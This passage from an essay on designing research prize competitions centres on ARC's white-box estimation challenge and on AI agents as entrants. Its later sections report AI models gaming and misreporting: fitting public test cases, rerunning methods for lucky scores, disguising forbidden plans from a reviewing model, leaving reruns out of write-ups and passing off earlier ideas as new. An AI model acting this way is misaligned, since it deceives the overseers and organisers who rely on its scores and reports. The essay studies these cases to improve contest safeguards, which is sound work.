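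The result also depends on whether the entrants have different ideas. If they all have the same idea, and it works either for everyone or for no one, two entrants who try it will each have an expected prize of $6,000. Only one entrant will then try it, and the chance of success stays at 15%. A large first prize can therefore encourage entrants to spread out over different ideas, if they know or can guess what the others are doing.

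When the top five share the prize money equally, this crowding hardly matters. Trying a novel method is worth $2,400 whether one entrant does it or five do, so entrants who care only about money will all use the known method.

### How many entrants to admit

In the Tullock model, each entrant works less as the field grows. But an organiser who needs only one good solution benefits from more attempts to choose from. Terwiesch and Xu (2008) combine the two effects in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*. They model an entry's quality as the sum of the entrant's expertise, the improvement from effort, and a random term. They point out that a research department would rather have one outstanding idea and 100 bad ones than 101 good ones.

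This table compares the two effects for an $80,000 prize. The middle columns use the Tullock formula with r = 1, and the last column shows the average value of the best of n draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Entrants | Effort per entrant | Total effort | Best random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $20,000 | $40,000 | 0.56 |
| 10 | $7,200 | $72,000 | 1.54 |
| 100 | $792 | $79,200 | 2.51 |

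Increasing the field from 10 to 100 entrants improves the best draw by almost one standard deviation but cuts each entrant's effort by 89%. The larger field is better if luck or the choice of approach matters a lot, and worse if the problem mainly requires sustained work.

Terwiesch and Xu also show that an organiser can recover some of the lost effort by paying more for a better winning entry instead of offering a fixed prize. *ARC Prize 2025* did something similar. It split $50,000 among the top five by rank, with half going to the winner, and kept a separate grand prize, which nobody claimed, for reaching a target.

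*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) used data from TopCoder, a platform for programming contests, to test the effect of extra rivals. TopCoder divided programmers into virtual rooms of up to 20 people, who had 75 minutes to solve three problems. Rooms working on the same problem differed slightly in size, largely because some people who signed up did not appear. The researchers compared 9,661 room-and-problem combinations, covering 645 problems, and adjusted for the programmers' skill ratings.

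Each additional rival lowered the average score in a room by 4.63 points, from a typical level of about 283. The top score fell by only 0.88 points, which was not statistically significant. Entrants apparently put in less effort when they faced more rivals, but the larger number of attempts made up for most of the loss in the top score.

The effect of extra rivals also depended on the type of problem. About half of the problems belonged to a single area, such as geometry, and usually had a standard solution. On these, each extra rival lowered the top score by 5.46 points. On problems that combined several areas, each extra rival raised the top score by 2.19 points. The difference of 7.65 points is statistically significant (standard error 3.10), but the gain of 2.19 is less certain, because the reported errors imply a standard error of about 1.9.

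The white-box challenge was more like the problems that combined several areas, since nobody knew in advance which approach would win, and that is a reason to admit everyone. But nearly all the TopCoder rooms had between 15 and 20 people, so the study does not show what happens with hundreds of teams. The Netflix Prize, for example, drew submissions from 5,169 individuals and teams. Every TopCoder contest also lasted 75 minutes, so entrants could vary only how hard they concentrated, not how many weeks they worked.

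Rivals discourage some contestants more than others. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015) studied 2,775 contestants in 755 contests with random assignment. Most did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better.

### Leaderboards and interim prizes

A public leaderboard can encourage entrants who are close to the lead and discourage those who are far behind. To estimate the overall effect, Lemus and Marshall (2021), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, used data from 57 Kaggle contests to fit a model in which entrants decide after each submission whether to make another or stop. They then used the model to calculate what would have happened if entrants had seen only their own scores.

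Leaderboards increased the number of submissions by 21% and the top score by 1.7% on average. Stronger entrants made most of the extra submissions. Leaderboards helped more when strong entrants' scores varied widely, because the lead then changed hands more often and entrants who were behind had more reason to continue. They made the top score worse in about a fifth of the contests.

As an independent check, Lemus and Marshall randomly assigned 220 students to 44 small contests, half of them with a leaderboard. The best predictions in each contest won a $50 gift card. Contests with a leaderboard received about 39 submissions on average, compared with about eight in the others, and had higher top scores. The effect was much larger than in their model, possibly because students without a leaderboard received no feedback at all, whereas entrants in the model still see their own scores.

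Seeing others' results can also discourage entrants when nobody knows whether a solution exists. Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of being workable, and each attempt at a workable idea has a 20% chance of success. An entrant who fails once and knows nothing about the others' results should lower the probability that the idea is workable to 44%. If the organiser announces every success as it happens, and ten entrants have each tried once without any announcement, the probability falls to about 10%, and they may all give up.

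*Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2017) examines how a contest should divide its prize and when it should announce successes. If a contest gives the whole prize to one winner and announces success immediately, changing only one of these rules doesn't increase innovation, but changing both can. Under some conditions, the best contest keeps successes secret until the end and divides the prize equally among everyone who succeeded. Entrants then don't learn that others have failed, and a late success still earns something.

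This kind of sharing is very different from paying the top five. In the ten-entrant example, if only successful novel methods could share the prize, the known method would earn nothing, so a lone novel attempt would still be worth $12,000. But the organiser must define success in advance, and a contest that ranks entries by error has no natural threshold for success.

An organiser can also pay some of the money before the contest ends. In *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests*, Lemus and Marshall (2025) propose prizes for whoever leads at a set time or first reaches a milestone. A single final prize gives entrants little reason to submit early, because rivals have plenty of time to overtake them. In the 2023 version, they estimate that a well-designed combination of simple prizes could match the results of a single final prize with about 52% of the money. If an organiser had to split the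 money the same way in every contest, the best division between a halfway prize and a final prize would be 30% and 70%.

The white-box challenge paid a third of its $150,000 for Phase 1, which is close to that division. But Phase 2 used different networks, so an early lead did not carry over as it does in the model. ARC Prize introduced interim prizes in 2026. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes $37,500 in awards for the best open-source entries at the end of June, which the organisers hoped would inspire people to try new ideas. But early prizes may discourage ideas that take months to develop, since a modified version of a known method is more likely to be ready in time.

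### Work that the ranking does not measure

Entrants divide their time between improving the score and other useful work, such as explaining why a method succeeds or testing it on different networks. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) shows that when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, and time spent on one task leaves less for another, higher pay for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. For instance, a school that pays teachers by test scores may get less teaching of anything the tests leave out. Sometimes the employer does better to pay a fixed wage, because people usually do some of each task without a bonus.

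Suppose a Phase 2 team that would otherwise win nothing could raise its chance of first place by five percentage points by spending another week on its score. That week would be worth $2,500 in expected prize money. A week spent understanding and explaining the method would have to raise the team's chance of winning the $20,000 judged prize by 12.5 points to be worth as much.

504aldo's entry, with its unexplained shortcut for fourth-order statistics, is consistent with this. An explanation would have been valuable to the Alignment Research Center but would not have improved 504aldo's rank. Smaller score prizes would reduce the incentive to tune, but also the total effort that the money attracts.

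### Entrants who want something other than money

Most of these models assume that entrants want only to maximise their expected winnings. Risk-averse entrants would find the novel method less attractive than the ten-entrant example suggests, and Moldovanu and Sela conjecture that enough risk aversion makes several prizes better than one.

Many people also enter for reasons other than money. Only about a third of TopCoder's algorithm contests offered cash, and its executives told Boudreau and colleagues that performance hardly differed without it. In the contests without prizes, each extra rival lowered the average score by 5.74 points, slightly more than in the full sample. Companies such as Google and Facebook encouraged some job applicants to get a TopCoder rating, and the top programmers cared a great deal about winning.

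Lemus and Marshall estimate that in most of the Kaggle contests they studied, entrants' total costs exceeded the prize. They probably overestimate these costs, because they multiply the number of submissions by the average cost of a possible submission, while in their model people submit only when the cost is low enough to be worthwhile. The estimate is therefore weak evidence that entrants were competing for more than the prize.

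Some behaviour in the white-box challenge is hard to explain by money alone. 504aldo helped rivals by releasing a high-ranking program while the contest was still open, and the entrant who submitted #314695 passed up an easy improvement in score.

Reputation can preserve the incentive to gamble even when an organiser divides the money equally, because the public remembers who came first. At TopCoder, Boudreau and colleagues found that first place brought much more reputation than any other position. Curiosity can also lead entrants to gamble. When the top five share $80,000 equally, the novel method in the ten-entrant example is worth $5,600 less than the known one, but an entrant will still try it if finding out whether it works is worth more than $5,600 to them.

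## Judged prizes and the sharing of methods

A judged prize pays for some work that a ranking does not reward, such as finding a new idea and explaining why it works. The white-box challenge offered $10,000 for the best algorithmic contribution in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2, alongside its larger score prizes.

### What the judges wanted

The Alignment Research Center planned to give the prize to the entry whose novel mechanistic ideas made the largest improvement over previously known methods. Judges cannot tell from a score whether an idea is new or how much of the improvement came from it. For example, skye_nygaard's faster matrix multiplication improved the leaderboard score about as much as the geometric design of inputs did. But a judge who reads the write-up can disregard the multiplication because it has nothing to do with neural networks.

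The judges prefer mechanistic methods, with some exceptions. They are interested in clever sampling if it is based on a structural observation about the networks, and they accept code written by a language model if people can understand it. According to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026), entrants may also train an estimator in advance on large sets of sampled data, but this is less likely to win the judged prize than a more theoretical entry.

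Even with a write-up, judges might disagree about whether some ideas are discoveries or fudge factors. *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that pscamillo cut a second-order method's squared error about threefold just by multiplying its estimates by 0.9921. The judges were less interested in finely tuned constants, and 0.9921 is one. But its success also shows that the method errs by nearly the same proportion on every network, and nobody has yet derived the number from theory.

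Entrants had to send a PDF tied to one graded submission from that phase, so a team could compete for the score prizes with one program and for the judged prize with another. In *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Team Puffi describes two final Phase 1 submissions that both combine evenly spread inputs with a control variate. The team's mechanistic entry had no chance of a score prize, but the team could still submit it for the judged prize.

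AIcrowd opened Phase 2 while it was still re-evaluating the Phase 1 entries and had not yet chosen the winner of the $10,000 prize. Entrants therefore began Phase 2 without knowing what kind of idea the judges preferred in Phase 1.

### A good idea with a middling score

The judges planned to start with the write-ups of the highest-scoring entries. At the town hall, the organisers said they would review roughly the top ten submissions, possibly more.

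In Phase 1, a strict top-ten cutoff would have excluded every published mechanistic method. According to the census, konstantin_baltsat's score of 1.44 × 10⁻⁷ ranked 40th, and the best published mechanistic method scored about six times worse. Judges would have had to read well past 40th place to find the kind of method they most wanted to reward.

It makes sense to start with the highest-scoring entries, because a high score is evidence that an idea works and takes far less time to check than a long derivation. The criterion on AIcrowd's challenge page also includes both the score and the ideas in the write-up. But the score compares an entry with every other kind of method, whereas the judges wanted to know how far a new idea had advanced mechanistic estimation. By that standard, Team Puffi's mechanistic method was a large advance, despite its poor score.

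The same page mentions another design, a prize for the clearest explanation of any entry that scores above a threshold. Rank among qualifying entries would not matter, but the choice of threshold would. In Phase 1, a threshold at plain sampling's score would have excluded the same mechanistic entries, whereas one at the score of the starter kit's covariance propagation would have admitted them. Judges could also read the best few entries of each kind. This would take little longer than reading the top ten, and judges would see every kind regardless of which scored better on the test networks.

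### Accuracy as one criterion among six

ARC Prize, the unrelated reasoning-puzzle competition, puts much more money into written explanations. In 2026 it offered $450,000 for papers, according to ARC Prize's *Paper Prize*. Each paper must describe a working entry in the contest, but the entry doesn't have to score well. Judges mark the paper from 0 to 5 on six equally weighted criteria. The marks in this table are for two hypothetical papers.

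| Criterion | What the judges assess | High score, thin explanation | Middling score, new idea explained well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The entry's result on the leaderboard | 5 | 2 |
| Universality | Whether the approach works on similar problems | 2 | 4 |
| Progress | Whether it helps anyone reach 85% | 4 | 4 |
| Theory | How well the paper explains why the approach works | 1 | 5 |
| Completeness | How fully it covers the entry | 3 | 5 |
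| Novelty | How new the approach is | 2 | 5 |
| Average | | 2.83 | 4.17 |

Under this rubric, full marks for accuracy are worth as much as one extra point on each of the other five criteria. A paper on an entry that solved no puzzles could average 4.17 and in principle win the top paper prize of $50,000. However, $375,000 of the prize money was in a pool for papers that average above 4.5. To qualify, a paper needs more than 2 out of 5 for accuracy even if it has full marks for everything else, so accuracy matters more for the pool than an equal weighting suggests.

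The contest's main track also had a judged prize. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* describes a $275,000 grand prize for the best write-up, equal to the track's eight rank prizes combined.

Entrants have won paper prizes without ranking among the top scorers. In 2025, ARC Prize paid $25,000 for the highest score and $50,000 for the best paper, *Less is More*, in which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau shows how a tiny network can solve puzzles by reasoning recursively. She is not listed among the top five scorers. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that the judges received 90 papers that year, up from 47 in 2024, and added five runners-up to the planned awards because of the papers' quality.

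*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the next contest drew 708 papers. Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place with a system that keeps a complete history of what a model has seen and done, and lets the model search that history with code. Yi-Chia Chen had the highest score on the main track's puzzles, 91.25%, and won roughly $450,000 across the score and paper tracks, so judged prizes can also go to the ranking's leaders. ARC Prize does not share the rubric marks, so outsiders cannot tell which criteria decided the awards.

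### A contest without a leaderboard

The Alignment Research Center had already run a contest with judges and no scores in early 2022. The contest was about eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. In its main example, an AI protects a diamond in a vault by operating controls too complicated for people to follow. People can watch the vault through a camera, but a thief or the AI could tamper with the camera. If people train the AI by rewarding answers that look right to them, it may learn to report what they would conclude from the video, even when the diamond is gone.

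An automatic grader cannot score this, because the cases that matter are those where the people marking the answers would be fooled. Entrants instead described a way to train the AI, and the judges looked for a counterexample, a situation in which an AI could do well in training and still answer dishonestly. One plausible counterexample was enough to defeat a proposal, even if the situation seemed unlikely.

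This is less subjective than giving a general mark for quality, because entrants can examine the counterexample and dispute it. The organisers received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Nobody had solved the problem, but the organisers paid for ideas that they had to work to defeat. They also used the entries to look for people to hire, which was the main purpose of the contest.

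A proposal may survive the method only because the judges were not clever enough to defeat it. The method would also suit the white-box challenge poorly, since every practical estimator there has some error and it is easy to construct a network on which a given estimator does badly.

### Why entrants keep quiet

Prizes also affect what entrants tell one another. In Phase 1 of the white-box challenge, nearly all of the 864 submissions that scored better than amalgonim's had no public write-up. According to the census, "score prizes reward silence" while contribution prizes reward publishing. Some entrants who published still withheld information. jamesrahenry left a sampling method out of a write-up while the contest was running, and konstantin_baltsat deliberately omitted his public rank from his.

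The judges received more than the public record shows, because entrants could email their write-ups privately, and at least one sent the organisers a fuller version than the one on the forum. The August update of *A technique census of Phase 1* added fourteen write-ups, most of which probably came out then because the deadline for the judged prize was near. Even with larger paper prizes, ARC Prize received only about one paper for every 12 teams in 2026.

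The leading teams have the most reason to keep their methods private. If publishing a method halved a team's chance of winning Phase 2's $50,000 first prize, a team with a 40% chance would lose $10,000 in expected winnings, and one with a 2% chance would lose $500. AIcrowd's community prizes, for which public write-ups could qualify, were worth between $500 and $5,000, so winning one could make up for the second team's loss but not the first's.

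Secrecy during a contest wastes effort because entrants repeat each other's work. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, konstantin_baltsat independently built the same geometric design as skye_nygaard, and five teams separately found that methods based on means and covariances could not compete. Five independent results are more convincing than one, but repeating the same failure was still a poor use of a six-week round.

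Organisers can make disclosure a condition of payment. A team in the white-box challenge must release its code under an open-source licence to collect any prize, and if it refuses, the money goes to the next eligible team. ARC Prize has a similar rule and removes prize-eligible teams that keep their solutions closed. Both rules take effect after the ranking is settled, so winners cannot lose their prize by publishing. But the white-box challenge's rule covers only a handful of teams per round, and the Phase 1 winners' code could not help entrants at the start of Phase 2 because AIcrowd had not yet chosen the winners.

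### Sharing code before the deadline

504aldo, a one-person team, published a complete third-order cumulant method about five weeks before Phase 2 closed. 504aldo wrote that they did not expect to catch the leaders and wanted to release the work while it could still help others. Along with the code, they listed 25 ideas that failed, with a measurement for each. Such a list earns no credit on a leaderboard, but 504aldo thought it would probably be more useful than the code to teams in the middle of the ranking.

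Rivals used the code at once and made 13 exact copies. This pleased 504aldo, who had released the program under a licence that allowed copying. Another participant changed one line that controls how finely the program divides its matrices. This lowered the score from 5.42 × 10⁻⁹ to 5.23 × 10⁻⁹ without changing the raw error.

That participant gained 14 places, but only reached around 80th. On 10 September, 504aldo's slightly worse score of 5.40 × 10⁻⁹ had ranked tenth, so dozens of teams must have passed it in the following weeks. Some of them probably had their own methods, but with so many copies and variants in circulation, the release very likely accounts for much of the change. An entrant who shares early can therefore lose more than a score prize. If judges read only the top ten entries, an entrant whose code helps others into the top ten may fall out of it and not be read.

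Publication also exposed a mistake in 504aldo's post. While answering the team that had questioned the shortcut for fourth-order statistics, 504aldo found that the post had confused two versions of the relationship behind the shortcut, one measured before each ReLU and one after. The version the program used fitted better than the post had claimed, and 504aldo corrected the mistake.

Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani tested the effects of early sharing in a field experiment, published in 2015 as *"Open" Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse*. They ran a computational biology contest on TopCoder and randomly assigned programmers to different disclosure rules. Under final disclosure, entries stayed secret until the contest ended. Under intermediate disclosure, entrants could see and reuse one another's solutions during the contest.

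Intermediate disclosure weakened the incentive to take part and work hard, since rivals could copy any improvement. But entrants built on the best solutions available, which helped them improve existing approaches efficiently. This reuse also led them to experiment less and try fewer kinds of solution.

504aldo's release resembles intermediate disclosure, although only one team chose to share and nobody assigned the others at random. The copies and the one-line improvement are examples of the reuse that Boudreau and Lakhani observed. The danger is that such reuse reduces the variety of methods. The leaders' programs were more accurate than 504aldo's, used less compute and, 504aldo suspected, worked quite differently. A team that switched to the published code may have abandoned work that would have led to a method like the leaders'.

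Shared beliefs can also narrow the range of methods entrants try. According to the census, several reports that a third-order correction made estimates worse stemmed from a sign error in a standard derivation. With the correct sign and accurate statistics, the correction reduced the error at the final step about tenfold. Entrants who trusted the earlier reports would have had no reason to try it.

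Early sharing therefore suits problems where someone has already found a good approach that others can improve. If nobody knows which approach will work, it is better to let teams search separately first. Most public write-ups appeared between the two rounds of the white-box challenge, so entrants had some time to search separately and some to build on shared methods. If Phase 1 had been judged faster, they could also have built on the winners' code.

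### Whether judges can be trusted

Judging takes a long time, and judges disagree. If reading and marking a paper takes an hour, one judge would need almost 18 working weeks to mark ARC Prize's 708 papers. One write-up in the white-box challenge has a 115-page appendix. But automatic scoring was slow in that challenge too, and the Phase 1 score prizes were still pending a re-evaluation when Phase 2 opened.

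*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) measured how well AI models judge research. Models chose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs, and their answers were compared with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper estimated that people would agree 77% of the time.

To see what these figures might mean for a prize, suppose that judges must choose the best of ten entries whose quality follows a normal distribution. If the correlation between a judge's marks and true quality is ρ, the judge orders a random pair correctly with probability

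1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

A judge who ranks 77% of pairs correctly has a ρ of 0.75, while one who ranks 60% correctly has a ρ of only 0.31. The best of ten entries is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean in quality. Multiplying 1.54 by ρ gives the average quality of the entry the judge would choose.

| Judge | Pairs ordered correctly | Average quality of the chosen winner |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 100% | 1.54 |
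| Average of three people | 85% | 1.37 |
| One person | 77% | 1.15 |
| Best AI model in *TASTE* | 60% | 0.48 |
| Random choice | 50% | 0 |

One human judge provides three quarters of the possible benefit, and averaging three people's marks raises that to almost nine tenths. This assumes that the experts' labels are correct and that the judges' mistakes are independent. Judges from a single research group probably make some of the same mistakes, so adding a second or third colleague would help less than the table shows, and adding an outside judge might help more.

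AI judges are a poor substitute so far. Even the best model scored only 60% on 92 pairs, with a standard error of about five percentage points, which is barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, two newer models scored close to chance and one scored below it.

Judges in the white-box challenge have an easier task than the experts in *TASTE*, who compared proposals, because the judges can read the code, see its graded score and ask whether removing an idea makes the result worse. The Alignment Research Center asked entrants to disclose how much of their code and text came from language models, and to label any explanation they had not validated. It warned that unhedged, dubious claims would make the judges more sceptical of the rest of a write-up and might lead them to skip the entry.

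Some of the subjectivity is deliberate, because the judged prize exists to pay for the research its sponsor wants. At the town hall, the organisers said they expected cumulant propagation to beat quasi-Monte Carlo sampling in the long run and found sampling less interesting as research. An entrant who disagrees may reasonably call that a bias. The organisers planned to test their expectation by building a strong quasi-Monte Carlo baseline of their own.

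## Competitions in which AI systems write the entries

An entrant with AI agents can try far more variants of a method than one working alone, because each attempt costs little. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid human researchers $150 an hour for up to eight hours to develop an idea, or up to $1,200 per idea. Their AI agents cost about $4 an hour. A team of five agents running for two days would cost $960 and produce roughly 150 scored methods, at about $6.40 each. The agent figures exclude the cost of graphics processors (GPUs). Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports a cost of $22 per agent-hour, including model training, for an earlier project.

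When attempts take little effort, entrants can try more of them and find more gaps in a scoring rule as well as more good ideas. Suppose that one variant in 200 is a real improvement, and that another one in 200 scores well only because of a gap. An entrant who tries 10 variants has about a 5% chance of finding each kind, and one who tries 500 has about a 92% chance. Organisers can therefore no longer assume that a gap is too obscure for anyone to find, and an agent that selects variants only by score will keep either kind.

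### Why the organisers encouraged AI use

The Alignment Research Center told entrants in the white-box challenge to use language models as much as they found helpful. It had come to think it could make progress on some of its core problems by hill-climbing, which means repeatedly changing a method and keeping the changes that improve a score. Language models were quickly getting better at hill-climbing, and the center wanted to be ready to use them.

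The organisers were unsure what they would learn from entries written mostly by a language model. A strong entry of this kind might not yield any insight that applied elsewhere, but they thought the experiment worthwhile anyway. The rules did not require entrants to understand their own code, although the organisers suggested that understanding it would help with the judged prize. Entrants were also responsible for making sure that their programs did not hack the FLOP counter, even if a model had written the code.

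### What entrants disclosed

Several entrants had AI systems do most of the work. *A technique census of Phase 1* describes *Phase 1 Report, Submission 327801*, the 82-page report that accompanies andrei_bulzan's entry. The entrant used "billions of tokens" from several families of models and did not edit a line of code by hand. Another entrant, replying to the census, said that Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had done most of the work. After a week without progress, this entrant gave Codex a goal and left it running, and the entry rose 10 to 15 places.

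Team Puffi used AI for coding, research, brainstorming and preparing its papers. The team complained of "research debt", in which the AI produced results faster than people could absorb them, and team members sometimes struggled to regain an overall view of the work. This is relevant to the organisers' doubt because an entrant who has lost track of why a method works cannot explain it to them.

All of this evidence comes from entrants who chose to publish, and nobody checked how much of the work AI had done. Only one write-up in the census included a statement that its author had not used a language model, and that statement covered only the writing. The contest had no comparison group, so we cannot tell from it whether AI made the entries better.

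The clearest case of misbehaviour comes from one entrant's log. During the warm-up round, the entrant had GPT-5.5 improve an estimator in a loop and noticed that the score had suddenly become much better. A second model checked the work and found that GPT-5.5 had been fitting the public test cases. The entrant then prohibited this and added regular checks. The private re-evaluation would have kept such an entry from winning a prize, but only after the entrant had spent weeks improving it. The first check happened only because the score had jumped, and slower overfitting might have looked like ordinary progress.

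### Did shared models lead teams to the same design?

According to the census, four teams (skye_nygaard, konstantin_baltsat, kaileh57 and Team Puffi) had independently built the same geometric design of 66,048 input directions by the end of Phase 1. andrei_bulzan suspected that entrants were converging on similar constructions because they were using the same AI models.

A good rival explanation is that the design is almost as good as possible, so competent teams could have arrived at it without any help from a shared model. kaileh57 proved that, in an idealised model of very wide networks, no fixed set of the same number of directions with non-negative weights can improve on the design's measure of error by more than 0.0233%. Another entrant tried a related design that has to cover the lengths of the inputs as well as their directions, but it needed 131,585 points, which would have slightly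 exceeded the budget.

Other experiments do show AI agents converging. On one of the problems that Chen and colleagues set, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic approach. They attribute this to the dominant literature, and the agents could also read one another's results. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that in a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible, every run of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 settled on shortening the training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9.0 and 9.75. Those two models come from different companies, so agents can converge without sharing a model. A common starting program and similar reading may be enough.

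Convergence matters most when the agents are wrong. If five teams each have a 20% chance of wrongly dismissing a good idea, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five dismiss it is 0.03%. If all five rely on the same model and share its mistakes, the chance is still 20%. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes this argument about safety research, where agents with the same weights and training data may make correlated errors. Nobody has traced the sign error that misled several Phase 1 teams about third-order corrections to a language model, but several AI assistants could repeat that sort of mistake.

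### A component that did nothing

Entry #327838 is a mechanistic estimator with trained parts. *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) lists Claude Opus 5 as a co-author. The entry passes means, covariances and a compressed form of the third-order statistics through all 32 layers, and corrects them along the way with small neural networks trained on 499,000 random MLPs. Its main part is an attention component that compares all the neurons in a layer and adjusts the estimates of how pairs of them vary together.

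After Phase 1 closed, Claude Opus 5 switched off the parts of the finished program one at a time. Removing the attention component, which accounted for 61% of the entry's computation, raised the raw error on 100 networks by only 0.02%, from 1.6325 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.6329 × 10⁻⁵. Training had reduced the component's output to almost nothing, and the entry's accuracy came from parts that used much less computation. Without the component, the entry would have used 5.5% of the budget instead of 13.6%, and its adjusted score would have been 1.50 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 1.95 × 10⁻⁶.

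The score penalised the waste but did not show which part was useless. If the entry had already been below the 10% floor, the waste would not have lowered its score. A judge who read only a description of the design would probably have credited the attention component with the entry's accuracy.

Pepper developed the program over about 110 experiments with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, so AI had a part in both the mistake and its discovery. People also build components that turn out to do nothing, and one entry cannot show whether AI makes this more common. To save computation, the component adjusted only one in eight pairs of neurons at each layer. In Pepper's tests, a component this sparse gained little even from exact third-order statistics, while a formula that needed almost no computation could make good use of them when applied to every pair. Pepper thinks training therefore came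 to rely on the formula. The program's other corrections may instead have made the component redundant, and Pepper did not run the experiment that could rule this out.

### Agents on a fixed score

The experiments of Chen and colleagues resemble a contest with better records. In each run, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce one fault in a small open model, such as deception or giving in to a user's mistaken belief. An agent proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The researchers studied ten faults, with three to five scored benchmarks for each. For every benchmark, they calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

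closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The final score was the geometric mean of these fractions, and was zero if any benchmark failed to improve. Like the product in the unlearning competition, this rule kept agents from winning on the easy benchmarks alone.

The researchers added several safeguards. They disqualified methods that clearly worsened the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Before each run, a separate copy of Claude read the code and rejected any that used benchmark data or answers copied from a stronger model. The researchers withheld the test questions from the agents and did not tell them about an additional benchmark for each fault, which tested whether the improvement was real.

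For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. When the researchers had agents optimise a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. This is probably the most useful result for organisers, because it suggests that scoring several measures of a property protects against narrow solutions.

The agents also did better than people on all seven faults for which the researchers had collected human ideas. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. But the 28 people each had to submit an idea without testing and revising it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 methods. If 150 methods were equally good, the one with the highest score would look about 2.6 standard deviations of measurement noise better than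 it was. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the human and agent results as directly comparable.

A monitoring program looked for cheating in the agents' records, and Claude reviewed the suspicious ones. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Some fell into more than one category:

| Type of cheating | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score | 26 |
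| Writing training data that imitated a benchmark's format | 10 |
| Disguising a forbidden plan from the reviewer | 8 |

Only one of these attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard, and that one was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. The 2.4% includes only cheating that the monitor caught, and the researchers say their agents were not trying hard to hide it.

### Agents asked for something new

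*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder task, in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training technique. The researchers compared the results with a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen.

By a generous measure, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its technique made training much slower. At equal running time, the part of its work that followed the task's rules achieved 15%. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical training to get a lucky result, and Fable 5 gave this as the only purpose of its repeated runs. Its write-up barely mentioned them, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. Both write-ups presented ideas from earlier work as new.

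The human method was probably in the newer models' training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method, which its entry did not disclose. A judge who did not know the original paper might have given the entry a prize for novelty.

The two studies can be reconciled because they set different tasks. Chen and colleagues chose well-studied faults with quick tests, so agents could take a published approach and improve it many times. Owen and Bye asked for a new technique that would improve on a strong baseline, and they tested it against only one human paper. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* likewise finds that agents make progress mainly when success is easy to verify. The white-box challenge's score prizes resemble Chen and colleagues' task, while its judged prize is closer to Owen and Bye's. AI entrants may therefore improve scores much sooner than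 they produce the ideas the organisers most want.

### Rules that matter more with AI entrants

Fresh tests matter more when agents write the entries, because an agent can easily try many variants until one scores well by luck. In the white-box challenge, ely2sh found that rotating a set of inputs could change the error on one network several-fold. An agent could try hundreds of rotations on the public networks and keep the best. That rotation's advantage would disappear on new networks, but only if entrants could not choose another after seeing them. Where training is random, organisers can rerun each entry. The image-classifier contest ran every solution 200 times.

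Agents can use the same knowledge of noise honestly. In a contest to speed up model training, Prime Intellect gave agents an estimate of how much scores varied by chance that was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agents measured the variation themselves, and those runs clustered near the top of the results. Organisers could publish an accurate figure, which would help honest entrants and show everyone which improvements are too small to trust.

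Submission caps limit how quickly an agent can learn from the official grader. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study received about 150 scores in at most two days, which would have taken 15 days under Phase 2's limit of ten a day. That limit would still have allowed 332 submissions in 34 days, as many as one Phase 1 entrant made over the whole round. A cap also doesn't restrict testing done without the official grader, so it is more useful for making hidden test cases and grader flaws harder to discover than for preventing overfitting to public test cases.

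Audits have to cover much more material. In three case studies at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, each run produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes full of jargon, and researchers who read the logs often formed wrong impressions (*Automated alignment runs are hard to study*). Models told to raise a score sometimes cheated openly, and it was hard to predict when they would. An AI reviewer can reduce how much people have to read, as in Phase 2, but it may have the same blind spots as the entrant if both use the same model.

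For judged prizes, organisers could adopt a rule from Chen and colleagues, whose agents had to describe each method before seeing its score and could not change the description afterwards. This makes it harder to invent a reason for a lucky result. Organisers could also require entrants to remove each main component in turn and report how the error changes. For #327838, those tests took minutes on a laptop.

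## Scoring for methods that work outside the competition

A winning method is useful after the competition only if it also works on problems it wasn't scored on. The easiest test is new cases of the same kind, such as new random networks of the same width and depth. A harder test changes the size of the problem or the dataset. The hardest is the problem the organisers originally cared about, which for the white-box challenge is finding rare, dangerous behaviour in trained AI systems.

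### New cases of the same kind

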